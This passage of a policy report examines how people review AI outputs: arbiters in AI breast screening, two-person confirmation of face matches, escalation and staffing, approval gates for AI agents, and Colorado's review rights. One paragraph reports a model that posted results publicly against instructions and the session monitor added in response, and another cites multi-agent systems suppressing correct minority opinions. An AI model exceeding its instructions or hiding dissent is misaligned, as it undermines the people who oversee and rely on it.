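The arbiters overruled 2,400 of the AI's recalls and were right in 96% of them. Of the 3,124 women without cancer whom the AI had flagged for recall, they overruled it on 2,307. The other 93 women on whom they overruled it had cancer. The original process had found 13 of these cancers at the time, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening.

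That easily passes the earlier break-even test, but the test counts a needless recall as equal to a missed cancer. The arbiters spared about 25 women a needless recall for each cancer they dismissed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much earlier treatment would have helped the women whose cancers were missed, which the study did not measure.

Some of the 93 dismissals were also reasonable on the evidence. Experts could locate the cancer in 84 cases, and in 36 of these the software had marked the wrong place. It had marked only the cancer in 24 cases and the cancer along with other spots in 20. In the remaining 4, the women had more than one tumour, and the software had marked one and missed another. The 24 cases are the clearest evidence that the arbiters dismissed useful information, although a correctly placed mark does not prove that a careful reader could have seen a tumour there.

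Wrong boxes may explain some of the dismissals. The overruled cancer cases had an average of 1.27 wrong boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Earlier scans may also have mattered. About 75% of the women in the overruled cancer cases had an earlier scan, compared with about half of all women in the arbitrations for the AI version. The software does not analyse earlier scans, so it cannot tell, as a reader can, that a marked area has not changed in three years. A lack of change is usually a good reason to dismiss the mark, but it is misleading when a tumour grows slowly. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable for women with earlier scans.

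### The cost in readers' time

For the women whose scans it could process, the software halved the number of ordinary readings. Overall, readings fell by 46%, because the other women would still need two human readers. But arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other centre.

Warren and colleagues estimate savings in total reading time of 36% and 44% at the two centres, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Under the same assumption, their published counts support smaller savings of 33% and 34%, even before including the women whom the software could not process.

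*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with many of the same authors, estimated a saving of 32% across five screening services. It assumed that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, based on timings that Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson published in 2005. In those timings, an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and a single reading took 25. Reading habits may have changed since then.

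The extra arbitration work can fall to different people from those who save reading time. According to Kelly and colleagues, some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations. Such a service could save hundreds of hours of reading and still run short of arbiters.

Kelly and colleagues also illustrate why it is risky to estimate the benefit of AI without real arbiters. When they simulated replacing the second reader with AI, the number of cancers flagged before arbitration rose by 18% to 20%, depending on the service's arbitration rule. When Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference that chance could explain.

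### A silent run at London screening sites

Kelly and colleagues also ran the Google software at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. It scored 9,266 women's scans without influencing their care. Nobody arbitrated its disagreements with the human readers, so the researchers could only predict how many arbitrations the software would cause in live use.

To limit extra work, the team decided in advance that the AI's recall rate should be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's, and that the predicted number of arbitrations should stay below 2.5 times the usual level. After two weeks, the AI had flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service, where the first reader recalled 3.8%, and 12.3% at the other, where the first reader recalled 5.3%. The team raised the score at which the AI flags a scan, and its rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while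 the first readers recalled 4.7% at both services. At the second service, the AI's rate was still more than five points above the first reader's, well outside the two-point limit.

The team set the original threshold using scans from 2016. By 2023, some sites had newer X-ray machines, and the human readers were recalling fewer women without cancer. In the older data, the software had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. A panel staffed for the arbitration rate in a retrospective study could therefore face a backlog within days of launch.

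### AI as a third reader

A programme can also keep both human readers and add the software as a third reader. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tried this on 15,356 women at six sites of one German screening unit in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If either found something suspicious, or if the software gave its highest risk score of 10, the case went to a consensus meeting of the two readers and a programme director, who could then see the AI's result. This is only partly third-person arbitration, because two of the meeting's three members have already given an opinion.

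The meetings led to 115 cancer diagnoses, 10 of them in women whom only the software had flagged. To find those 10, the panel discussed 861 extra cases (2,264 instead of 1,403) and recalled 149 extra women (838 instead of 689), or about 86 discussions and 15 recalls for each additional cancer. The software also gave lower scores to 13 cancers that the human readers caught, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative, so it would have been a poor substitute for both readers.

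The nine invasive cancers that only the software flagged were all of a type that tends to grow slowly. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that finding more of these could mean treating some tumours that would never have caused harm. They also counted every dismissed case as cancer-free without waiting for interval cancers. The panel dismissed 712 of the 861 extra cases, and the study cannot show how many of those women had a tumour.

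A much larger trial, EDITH, will follow the effects on real patients. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that Cambridge began recruiting in November 2026 and that the trial is to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 UK sites. dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* describes three randomly assigned groups. One has standard double reading. In the other two, one person reads each scan with a low likelihood of cancer, and two people read each scan with a high likelihood.

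Press accounts differ on who grades the likelihood of cancer. dpa-AFX says NHS experts do it. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, citing the BBC, reports that the software grades scans before the human readers in one group and checks them afterwards in the other. If the software does the grading, its threshold will determine which women get a second human opinion, and therefore in which cases two human readers can disagree.

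### Choices in designing a panel

#### Whether arbiters know which judgement came from the AI

Arbiters seem to hold AI to a higher standard than radiologists. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, also used AI as a third reader. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the consensus panel recalled 14.2% of women flagged by only one radiologist, but 4.6% of those flagged only by the AI. Of the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. That works out to about 5 cancers per 1,000 women flagged by only one radiologist and 10 per 1,000 flagged only by the AI.

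These figures suggest that the panel was too sceptical of the AI, too trusting of colleagues, or both, but the panel may instead have correctly picked out the few AI flags that mattered. The investigators planned to use interval cancers to check whether it had.

Hiding the source of each flag would stop arbiters from discounting one merely because software raised it. A programme could do this by redrawing the human reader's marks in the same style as the AI's. But knowing the source also helps arbiters. If an arbiter knows that a flag came from software that ignores earlier scans, she can check those scans herself. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers seemed to correct more errors when they knew whose work they were checking.

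A panel can have both advantages by giving a provisional answer with the source hidden and a final one after learning the source. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the arbiters looked at the current and earlier scans before seeing either opinion, but they gave only a final answer, so nobody can tell how often the opinions changed their minds.

#### Whether arbiters see the marked region

An arbiter who learns only that the software recommends a recall has to search four images for something that may be barely visible. A box on the image directs her to it, but a wrong box can lead her to dismiss a correct warning. The arbiters in the study by Warren and colleagues saw boxes without scores, so a box that had barely passed the threshold looked the same as one the software rated very highly. The researchers suggest showing a confidence value for each box and the type of abnormality it marks.

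The reason for a flag is also useful in practice because the NHS's national screening software requires a reason for each recall. Google's system does not supply one, according to Kelly and colleagues. Arbiters who uphold its flags therefore have to work out for themselves what the clinic should investigate.

#### What triggers arbitration

The AI's threshold for flagging scans determines how many cases the consensus panel reviews. In Norwegian data on 122,969 examinations, two human readers sent 8.8% of cases to consensus. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* estimates that replacing one reader with AI would raise this share to 10.4% if the AI flagged as many scans as an average radiologist, and to 14.2% in another scenario.

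One threshold may not suit every kind of finding. In Lehnen and colleagues' data, the software's weaker alarms about calcium deposits contained no cancers, while several of the cancers it missed were masses that scored 9, just below the cut-off. Dropping those alarms and flagging masses that scored 9 would have raised the number of cancers flagged from 102 to 107, and the number of women flagged from 1,223 to 1,759. Because the researchers devised this rule after seeing the results, a programme would need to test it on new cases.

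Another option is to ask the original reader to reconsider before involving a panel. The German programme that Eisemann and colleagues studied did this when the software raised an alert. Of the 1,077 women whose assessments radiologists then changed, the programme recalled 541. This saves the panel's time, but the first check falls to the person with the most reason to defend the original answer. At the other extreme, Warren and colleagues mention sending cases that the software flags with very high confidence straight to recall. That would stop a sceptical panel from dismissing the software's strongest warnings, but nobody would check those warnings until the woman reached the clinic.

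#### Whether overruled cases get earlier follow-up

Arbitration usually ends with a decision to recall the woman or not, and in the NHS a woman who is not recalled waits three years for her next scan. But of the 2,400 women whose AI flags the arbiters overruled, 93 (3.9%) were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study.

Warren and colleagues suggest earlier follow-up or additional imaging for certain groups. For example, a programme could invite women back after one year if the software had flagged them but arbiters had decided against recall. Inviting all of them would mean an extra appointment for about 5% of screened women, and about 25 in every 26 of those invited would have no cancer to find. The programme could instead start with women for whom the software had marked a single region with a high score. No one has yet shown that this finds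 cancers early enough to help, and some of the 93 tumours may not have been visible after a year either. Still, follow-up would give arbiters a way to express doubt, and the programme would learn sooner when they had been wrong.

### Where nobody learns the truth

A bank could use the same procedure for loans, with a third person settling disagreements between a credit officer and an AI system. But the bank cannot observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it could find that its arbiters side with the officer 95% of the time without knowing whether they are right to do so. In ScreenTrustCAD, the diagnoses helped show whether such a pattern was justified.

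The bank can at least measure consistency by giving the same disputed files to two arbiters who do not know each other's decisions. If they often disagree, an applicant's chances depend on which arbiter reviews her file, and the bank needs clearer criteria or different arbiters. Even if they agree, they may share the same prejudice.

The bank could approve a small random sample of the applications that its arbiters would have refused and see how many borrowers repay. Some would default, and the bank would have to exclude applicants whom a loan could push into serious debt. A hiring panel has no outcome as clear as repayment to check its decisions against. It can apply published criteria and explain its choice, which may make the result easier to accept, but it cannot demonstrate its accuracy as a screening programme can.

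### When minutes matter

Some delay is also acceptable in screening. NHS readers aim to get results to women within two weeks, and at the London sites the first human reading happened a median of two days after the scan. Arbitration may take only a couple of minutes, but someone qualified has to be free to do it.

If software flags a possible brain bleed in an emergency patient and the radiologist sees nothing, the alert is unlikely to change her mind. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists said they trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression, while 33 trusted it when it agreed with them. A third opinion could therefore be valuable, but only if a second radiologist is on call and can open the scan at once. The second radiologist would also need protection from too many false alarms, since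 22 of the 65 said that the time spent checking these outweighed the tool's benefits.

While she looks, the hospital needs a provisional rule. Alerting the surgical team does little harm, because the hospital can cancel the alert a few minutes later. The choice is harder if the patient may have a blocked artery instead, because a clot-dissolving drug can make a bleed much worse, but brain tissue can die if the drug is delayed. When people have only seconds to act, as in the cockpits over Überlingen, there is no time for a third opinion, so everyone involved has to know beforehand whose instruction to follow.

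## Second approvals and escalation within an organisation

Arbitration begins once two judgements differ. An organisation can also require a *second approval*, where two people must agree before an action goes ahead and either can block it, even if nobody has objected. For example, if a bank's software recommends freezing a customer's account, the account stays open until two employees approve the freeze. Escalation instead moves the case to someone with more authority or expertise, such as the head of the fraud team, who can decide it alone.

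Like the earlier rule of acting only if both say yes, requiring a second approval prevents many wrong actions but also blocks some right ones. It therefore suits actions that can safely be delayed and would do serious harm if they were wrong.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions, recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings. If the overseers disagree with each other, or one of them disagrees with a system that reports high confidence, it recommends a documented tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management. The checklist includes no measurements of how well these procedures work.

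### Two people must confirm a face match

The AI Act requires a second approval for remote biometric identification. The European Commission's text of Article 14(5) bars a deployer from taking any action or decision based on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule applies from 2 December 2027. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, remote biometric identification excludes one-to-one checks of whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone recognising its owner.

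The requirement for a second check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could remove the check in cases where a false match can lead to someone being detained. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the part of the preamble that explains the rule, justifies the exception only by the "specificities" of these areas. Speed is a plausible reason to skip the check when an officer is following a suspect through a railway station, but a poor one when police are preparing an arrest warrant.

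The recital also allows the two verifiers to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. The operator may have chosen the image and run the search, so the second verifier has to be able to catch mistakes in those steps too. The recital adds that the checks should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that logging them automatically could be enough.

If one verifier confirms the match and the other does not, the deployer lacks two confirmations and cannot act on the identification. Article 14(5) does not say whether the deployer may ask a third person. Two confirmations would arguably satisfy the words "at least two" however many people were asked.

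Asking more people after two verifiers disagree can quickly weaken the safeguard. Suppose each verifier has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming a false match, independently of the others. If two verifiers must both confirm, a false match passes 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). That rises to 10.4% if a third person breaks ties, and to 26% if the deployer may ask up to five people until two say yes. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025) advises deployers to have a procedure to ensure the two separate verifications. The same procedure could rule out asking anyone else after a split unless new evidence appears, such as a clearer photo.

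The article also leaves open whether the second verifier may see the first one's answer. "Separately" suggests that she should at least form her own view, and hiding the answer is the simplest way to ensure this. The meaning of "action" is less clear. If the verifiers disagree, a strict reading would stop an investigator from even using the match as a lead, while a looser one would let her look for other evidence but not detain anyone.

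### What the second person has to check

A case in the United States, where the AI Act does not apply, shows how two people could confirm a match and still accuse the wrong woman. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that in April and May 2025, someone used stolen identities and fake ID to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from a fake ID through facial recognition software. The software returned a social-media photo of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, as a possible lead, and Fargo police obtained a warrant.

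Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she spent nearly six months in custody. Part of her detention in Tennessee was also for unrelated probation violations. After her lawyer produced bank records supporting her claim that she was in Tennessee during the thefts, the detective, prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges while the investigation continued.

MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that Fargo's detectives mistakenly assumed West Fargo had searched surveillance photos of the woman in the banks as well as the fake ID. West Fargo had searched only the ID. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, pointed out that the photo on a fake ID doesn't necessarily show the person using it.

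If the thief had put Lipps's picture on the ID card, a second officer who compared it with Lipps's photo would have been right to confirm the match, but the arrest would still have been wrong. The detectives' mistake was to treat the face on the card as the face of the person at the counter. A second reviewer therefore has to establish where the searched image came from and what it proves before comparing the candidate with the surveillance footage. According to Lipps's lawsuit, her features, build and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the footage.

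Even a careful comparison with the right footage may not catch a false match, because a face search picks people who look like the suspect. If one person in 100,000 looks similar enough to fool an examiner, a database of ten million people will contain about 100 of them. An officer who agrees that the candidate looks like the suspect adds little to what the software already found.

Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) describes another disputed arrest, that of Kylese Perryman, whom police detained for five days over a carjacking and robberies. According to the lawsuit, a detective compared his booking photos with surveillance photos and identified him as the suspect. Perryman's lawyers say that work time sheets and phone data placed him elsewhere, and that he was much taller and thinner than the suspect. The role of facial recognition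 is unclear, because the county has said that its images were not clear enough to proceed with. Whether software or a person made the first mistake, comparing the faces again did not correct it, but calling his employer might have.

The second person should therefore look for evidence that does not depend on anyone's face, especially evidence that could rule the candidate out. In Lipps's case, this meant her whereabouts, her bank transactions and any witnesses. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her allegation that the detective sought the warrant without such corroboration. The city disputes this, saying in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* that investigators also used other methods, but it acknowledges that its police had no formal written policy on facial recognition and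 no in-house training.

The two police departments also drew different conclusions from the same lead. West Fargo police say they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own theft case. According to Lipps's lawsuit, as reported in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, an investigator there considered her a suspect but declined to seek a warrant. The departments were investigating different thefts, but if Fargo had needed West Fargo's approval before seeking a warrant, someone might have mentioned that the search had used only the fake ID.

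Fargo's police will now use only state or federal intelligence centres for face searches, according to KFGO (2026). They will also send all facial recognition results to a commander for monthly review, as IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error* reports. A monthly review could have shortened Lipps's detention if the commander had asked which image West Fargo had searched. But it is not a second approval, because police can make an arrest before the commander sees the file. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists enough similar cases in other cities to justify a check before each arrest, though it doesn't show how often face searches lead police to the wrong person.

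### How to escalate a case

Two approvers who disagree need somewhere to send the case, and so does an employee who doubts an output but lacks the authority to reject it. Suppose a bank's software recommends whether to release or stop each payment, and a clerk disagrees when it recommends stopping a customer's deposit on a house. A workable escalation procedure has to settle five things in advance.

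The first is the *trigger*. Having the software escalate whenever its confidence is low is convenient but unreliable. According to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), most systems can't accurately detect their own limits and may fail to hand over control when they should. The bank can add triggers independent of the software's confidence, such as a clerk's objection, a payment above €50,000 or a missing document. It can also escalate a small random sample of cases, which may reveal types of error nobody anticipated.

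The *recipient* should be a named person with a named deputy. If the case goes to a shared mailbox, everyone can assume someone else is handling it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Seniority guarantees only authority. A director may be entitled to release the deposit but know little about fraud, and a manager whose bonus depends on the number of payments stopped is not independent.

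The clerk then has to pass on the evidence, meaning the case record and a clear statement of what is in dispute and what nobody has checked. "Possible fraud, please decide" is too little. If the note reads "New account number, customer says the seller's lawyer sent it by email, nobody has phoned the lawyer", the recipient knows what to do next. A note from West Fargo that the fake ID had been searched but the surveillance photos had not might have prevented Lipps's arrest.

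The bank should set the deadline by working backwards from the time when delay would cause harm. If the seller needs the money by 16:00 and the transfer takes 30 minutes, someone must decide by 15:30. The head of fraud could have until 14:30, and if she hasn't decided by then, the case would pass to her deputy.

Finally, the procedure has to say *what happens if neither answers*. There are four main options.

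| Default | Suitable example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Deleting old customer files | The delay may decide the case, as when a buyer loses a house |
| Refuse the proposed action | Detaining someone on a disputed face match | Inaction may also do harm |
| Revert to manual work | Assessing a claim without the system's score | Too few staff may still know how |
| Proceed and review | Paying a claimant a small provisional sum | The review may never take place |

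Whether refusing is the cautious choice depends largely on what the bank or agency refuses. If software recommends rejecting a benefit claim and nobody answers the escalation, blocking the rejection still leaves the claimant without money. Paying her provisionally may do less harm, even if the agency later has to recover the money. But the bank should probably not release the house deposit to an unverified account number, because a fraudster could move the money within minutes. The clerk could instead hold the payment and warn both parties of the delay.

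Manual work is an option only if the organisation maintains the ability to do it. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing staff without the system's support. An organisation that proceeds before a review also needs to fix a review date and make someone responsible for it, since a case will rarely seem urgent once it has been decided.

### How many reviewers the queue needs

Each escalation takes someone's time, so the bank has to work out the staffing before it sets the triggers. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases a day, escalates 4% of them and spends 6 minutes reviewing each escalated case. That makes 400 reviews and 40 hours of work a day. If each reviewer has 6 productive hours a day, the bank needs about 7 reviewers (40 ÷ 6 ≈ 6.7). If it escalates 8%, it needs 80 hours and about 13 reviewers. Requiring two people to review each escalated case would also double the review hours.

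These staffing levels leave almost no slack. Seven reviewers can handle 420 cases a day, so if one is ill, 40 of the day's 400 cases go unfinished. Thirteen reviewers can handle 780 of the 800 cases at the higher rate, so the bank would need a fourteenth to finish every case the same day. The rate can also rise without warning, as the London breast screening sites found when software flagged far more scans than planned. If the bank still has seven reviewers when its rate reaches 8%, it will have 380 unfinished cases after the first day and 1,900 after five.

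The team can avoid that backlog by spending just over 3 minutes on each case instead of 6. A reviewer who has to finish 114 cases a day will look for the quickest acceptable answer, which is usually to approve the output, especially if rejecting it takes more effort. DLA Piper notes that at high volume, that difference in effort can turn a tool that supports decisions into one that effectively makes them. Managers are likely to praise the reviewers who clear the queue, because they can see the backlog every morning, while a wrong approval may surface months later or never.

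Escalating more cases can reduce the number of errors caught. Suppose the original 400 cases include 40 wrong outputs, and reviewers with 6 minutes per case catch 80% of them, or 32. The bank then doubles the number of escalations, which brings in 10 more wrong outputs. If reviewers with half the time per case catch only 50%, they find 25 of the 50, which is 7 fewer than before.

The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, realistic time for each review, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after emotionally demanding decisions. A workload limit solves the problem only if the bank also decides what happens to the cases above it. Otherwise those cases wait, and managers will be tempted to raise the limit. The bank can apply its safe default to the excess cases, borrow trained staff, or narrow the triggers to the cases where review helps most.

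The checklist also calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt the entire system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. Halting the system is a better response to a sudden jump in escalations than asking seven people to work twice as fast. The EDPS says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until someone has fixed it.

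### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one task. If it takes 200 and an employee spends 30 seconds approving each, approval takes 100 minutes, and by the end she will probably be clicking without reading. If she reviews only the finished result, the agent may already have paid a supplier or deleted a file. The organisation has to choose which actions need approval and make the software hold those actions until someone approves them.

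*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes a design that assigns each case to one of four tiers. The system completes cases in the "auto" and "spot check" tiers, and suspends cases in the "gate" and "hold" tiers for a person to review. Seck distinguishes this from a system whose output people can merely override, because a suspended action can't go ahead if everyone is too busy to look.

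Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against refusals to authorise medical treatment and reports 10 correct answers, compared with 6 and 5 for two simpler agent designs. According to the paper's summary, the system got two cases wrong, which is inconsistent with a score of 10 out of 11, but both went to a person before anything happened. That is encouraging, though a system that suspended all 11 cases would also have let no error through. Eleven cases are too few to show how the design would perform in an insurer's daily work.

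A reviewer who approves actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. An agent may have separate permissions to read customer records, write a summary and email a business partner. If it does all three in turn, it may send out confidential data even though each step looked acceptable. The reviewer needs to see the planned sequence and its intended result. Her approval should also cover a specific action, so that the agent has to ask again if the recipient or the amount changes.

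OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that posted its results publicly despite instructions to post them only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the system had acted before anyone saw the conflict. OpenAI then paused internal access and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if it was a false alarm. In OpenAI's own evaluation, which replayed a small set of earlier problem cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI has also had to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which would otherwise give the user too many alerts to review, as false alarms can for an arbiter.

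#### Limits on what an agent may do

If an agent lacks permission to delete files, nobody has to decide whether to approve a deletion. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends this idea to agents that delegate work to other agents. An agent may pass on fewer permissions than it has, but not more, and its effective authority is limited to the unexpired permissions that everyone in the delegation chain shares.

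An employee who can read, send and delete files might give an agent permission only to read and send them. If that agent delegates a search to a second agent with read-only permission, the second agent cannot send or delete anything, whatever instructions it encounters. An agent's permissions can also depend on what it has already done. For example, an agent that has read a confidential file might lose permission to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session.

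Tallam's design also offers more choices than yes or no. If an agent proposes a €900 refund, the system could:

- pause the action
- escalate it to a manager
- narrow the agent's permissions, for example to refunds below €100
- modify the action, for example by lowering the amount
- defer it until the customer has returned the goods
- roll it back after payment

Rolling back is the weakest of these, because the customer may already have spent the money. If a required approval is missing, the action stays blocked. That is a good default for a refund but could be a bad one for an agent partway through restoring a hospital's computer network.

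Tallam measured a working version of the design's central decision software, but argues for the safety properties without formally proving them and leaves a full test of the design with live agents to future work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each agent to a legally responsible person and checking the agent's actions against legal limits as it works. The paper also lists empirical validation as an open question.

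#### When the agent disagrees with its instructions

Suppose an employee tells an AI agent to pay an invoice, and the agent notices that the bank details differ from those on the supplier's earlier invoices. It should hold the payment, report the difference to a named person with both invoices attached, and wait for a reply. It should not cancel the contract or report the supplier to the police on its own initiative. The employee may know that the supplier has changed banks, and if she doesn't, she can phone and ask. If nobody answers, the supplier will be paid late, but that is better than sending the money to a fraudster.

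This arrangement lets the organisation use what the agent notices while leaving the decision with a person. That person may ignore the agent when it is right, so a serious objection should follow the same escalation procedure as a clerk's, with a deputy and a deadline. The objection must also reach that person intact. Seck cites research by Gu and colleagues on 3,600 medical cases, in which systems of several AI agents suppressed correct minority opinions in 24% to 38% of cases. If one agent summarises the work of five others, the software should therefore send the reviewer any objection in its original wording, alongside the summary.

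## Human review requested by the person affected

A rejected tenant or job applicant can ask for human review only if she learns that a system influenced the decision, and she then depends on the organisation that rejected her to review it. By contrast, a clerk who doubts an output can escalate the case because she knows about the output and works for the organisation that will decide.

### What a usable review needs

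Suppose a letting company rejects Ana because screening software gave her 38 out of 100. The software scored her low because it matched her with the eviction of another woman with the same name. Ana needs eight things to get the decision corrected.

1. *Notice.* Someone has to tell her that software scored her. Otherwise she will probably assume that another applicant earned more.
2. *Reasons.* "You did not meet our standards" gives her nothing to dispute, but "an eviction in 2022" does.
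3. *Access to the data.* She has to see the eviction record, with its address and court, to show that it isn't hers.
4. *A way to object.* If the online form accepts no attachments, the reviewer will have only the file that misled the software.
5. *A qualified reviewer.* The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the rejection and enough knowledge to recognise a mismatched record. Someone who only checks that the software ran without a fault will confirm the rejection.
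6. *A deadline.* Without one, the company can leave her request unanswered until she gives up.
7. *A reasoned answer.* "We have confirmed our decision" doesn't show whether anyone opened her evidence, so she can't tell what to challenge next.
8. *A remedy.* If the flat has gone, an apology doesn't house her. The company could offer her the next comparable flat and remove the eviction from her file.

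If each of the eight steps works for 90% of wrongly rejected applicants, independently of the others, only 43% get through all of them (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). If seven steps work perfectly but the company never tells applicants about the software, hardly any will get through all eight. A low number of requests is therefore poor evidence that a company's decisions are right.

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, made a similar argument in a comment to Colorado's regulators, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough unless the person can identify the grounds for the decision and investigate what may be wrong with them.

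### Colorado's right to human review

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that process personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. The person can ask for human review if the output *materially influences* an adverse decision about matters such as a job, home, loan, insurance policy or school place.

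The statute sets four conditions for *meaningful human review*, according to Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). The reviewer must be trained for such reviews, consider the relevant available evidence, not simply default to the output, and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the statute does not define.

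Many people fall outside the Act. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that the Act generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and excludes fraud prevention. The Colorado Department of Law also believes the Act does not apply to state and local governments. A hospital patient, a customer whose bank freezes her account over suspected fraud and a person whose county denies her a benefit may therefore lack the right to request human review.

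The Department adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. It had published drafts in August and October and revised the first after more than sixty comments, so the adopted rules may differ from the drafts in some details.

#### From the rejection to the request

Under the adopted rules, the deployer has 30 days after an adverse decision to send the person a disclosure that explains the system's role. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) went into detail about its contents:

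- A reference to the deployer's "internal standards" would be too vague, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough.
- If a risk score was a principal reason, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In the draft's example, a tenant learns that software put her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100.
- If one fact led to automatic rejection, such as a credit score of 580, the deployer would have to identify it.
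- If the person asked for more information, the deployer would have to name every source of her data, including any data broker and the place where the broker got it.

The last requirement would help Ana most, because she could ask the broker or court to correct the record before she loses another flat over it. The draft also made a deployer non-compliant if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for the system's influence, which would be a serious problem for a company where nobody can explain the software's scores.

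Some of the draft's examples would still not tell people enough to find errors in their files. The draft listed "health condition information" as a specific reason, although this doesn't tell the person which illness the file lists or whether the listing is correct. Someone rejected for "length of employment" can't tell whether the file lists her twelve years in a job as two. Thornhill addressed this problem in a comment by asking for reasons specific to the decision, so that people would learn the grounds for a challenge as well as the categories of data.

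The August draft required at least two ways to submit a request, available at any hour and monitored by someone able to process it, to make objecting easier. But a deployer could refuse to accept additional information until the person asked for human review. An applicant rejected because her file lacked a licence number would have to request a full review just to supply it, which wastes both sides' time.

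The right to correct data also covers only facts. Venable notes that employers need not correct opinions, predictions or scores. Ana can have the eviction removed from her file, but she can't demand a higher score. The correction gets her the flat only if someone then reconsiders the decision.

#### Who conducts the review

The statute's four conditions, as Venable summarises them, do not include independence. The employee who approved Ana's rejection could meet all four and still be reluctant to admit a mistake. The August draft covered the reviewer's independence and subject knowledge as well as authority and training, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026). A large employer can meet an independence requirement by sending the case to another department. In a three-person letting agency, everyone may have discussed Ana's application, so the agency might have to pay an outsider to review it.

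Training is easy to document, but a certificate of attendance is weak evidence of a reviewer's ability. Test cases like those described earlier, such as a file that includes someone else's eviction, would show whether she can find the mistakes that people complain about.

In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026), who writes a newsletter on recruiting, quotes the adopted rules, under which AI "may not assist" in the review. The ban is sensible because a reviewer who asks a second system for advice, or asks the first one again, may defer to it just as her colleague did, and the applicant then gets no independent judgement.

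On a strict reading, the ban would also keep the reviewer from using the quickest test of whether the eviction caused Ana's rejection, which is to delete the eviction and run the software again. If the score rises from 38 to 81, the eviction was the cause. The company could perhaps have another employee run the test after the reviewer has decided, to find out what went wrong.

A reviewer can probably still translate Ana's documents by machine if the adopted ban has the same scope as the August draft's. The draft's ban covered automated decision-making technology, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, and the statute excludes tools used solely to translate or summarise information.

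#### Deadlines and pausing the decision

The deployer has to confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, according to Staney. A person who asks for more information about the system should get it within 15 days.

If the company sends its disclosure on day 30 and Ana requests a review the same day, she may wait until day 75 for an answer. If she asks for more information first, because she doesn't yet know what to dispute, she may wait until day 90, long after most landlords will have found another tenant.

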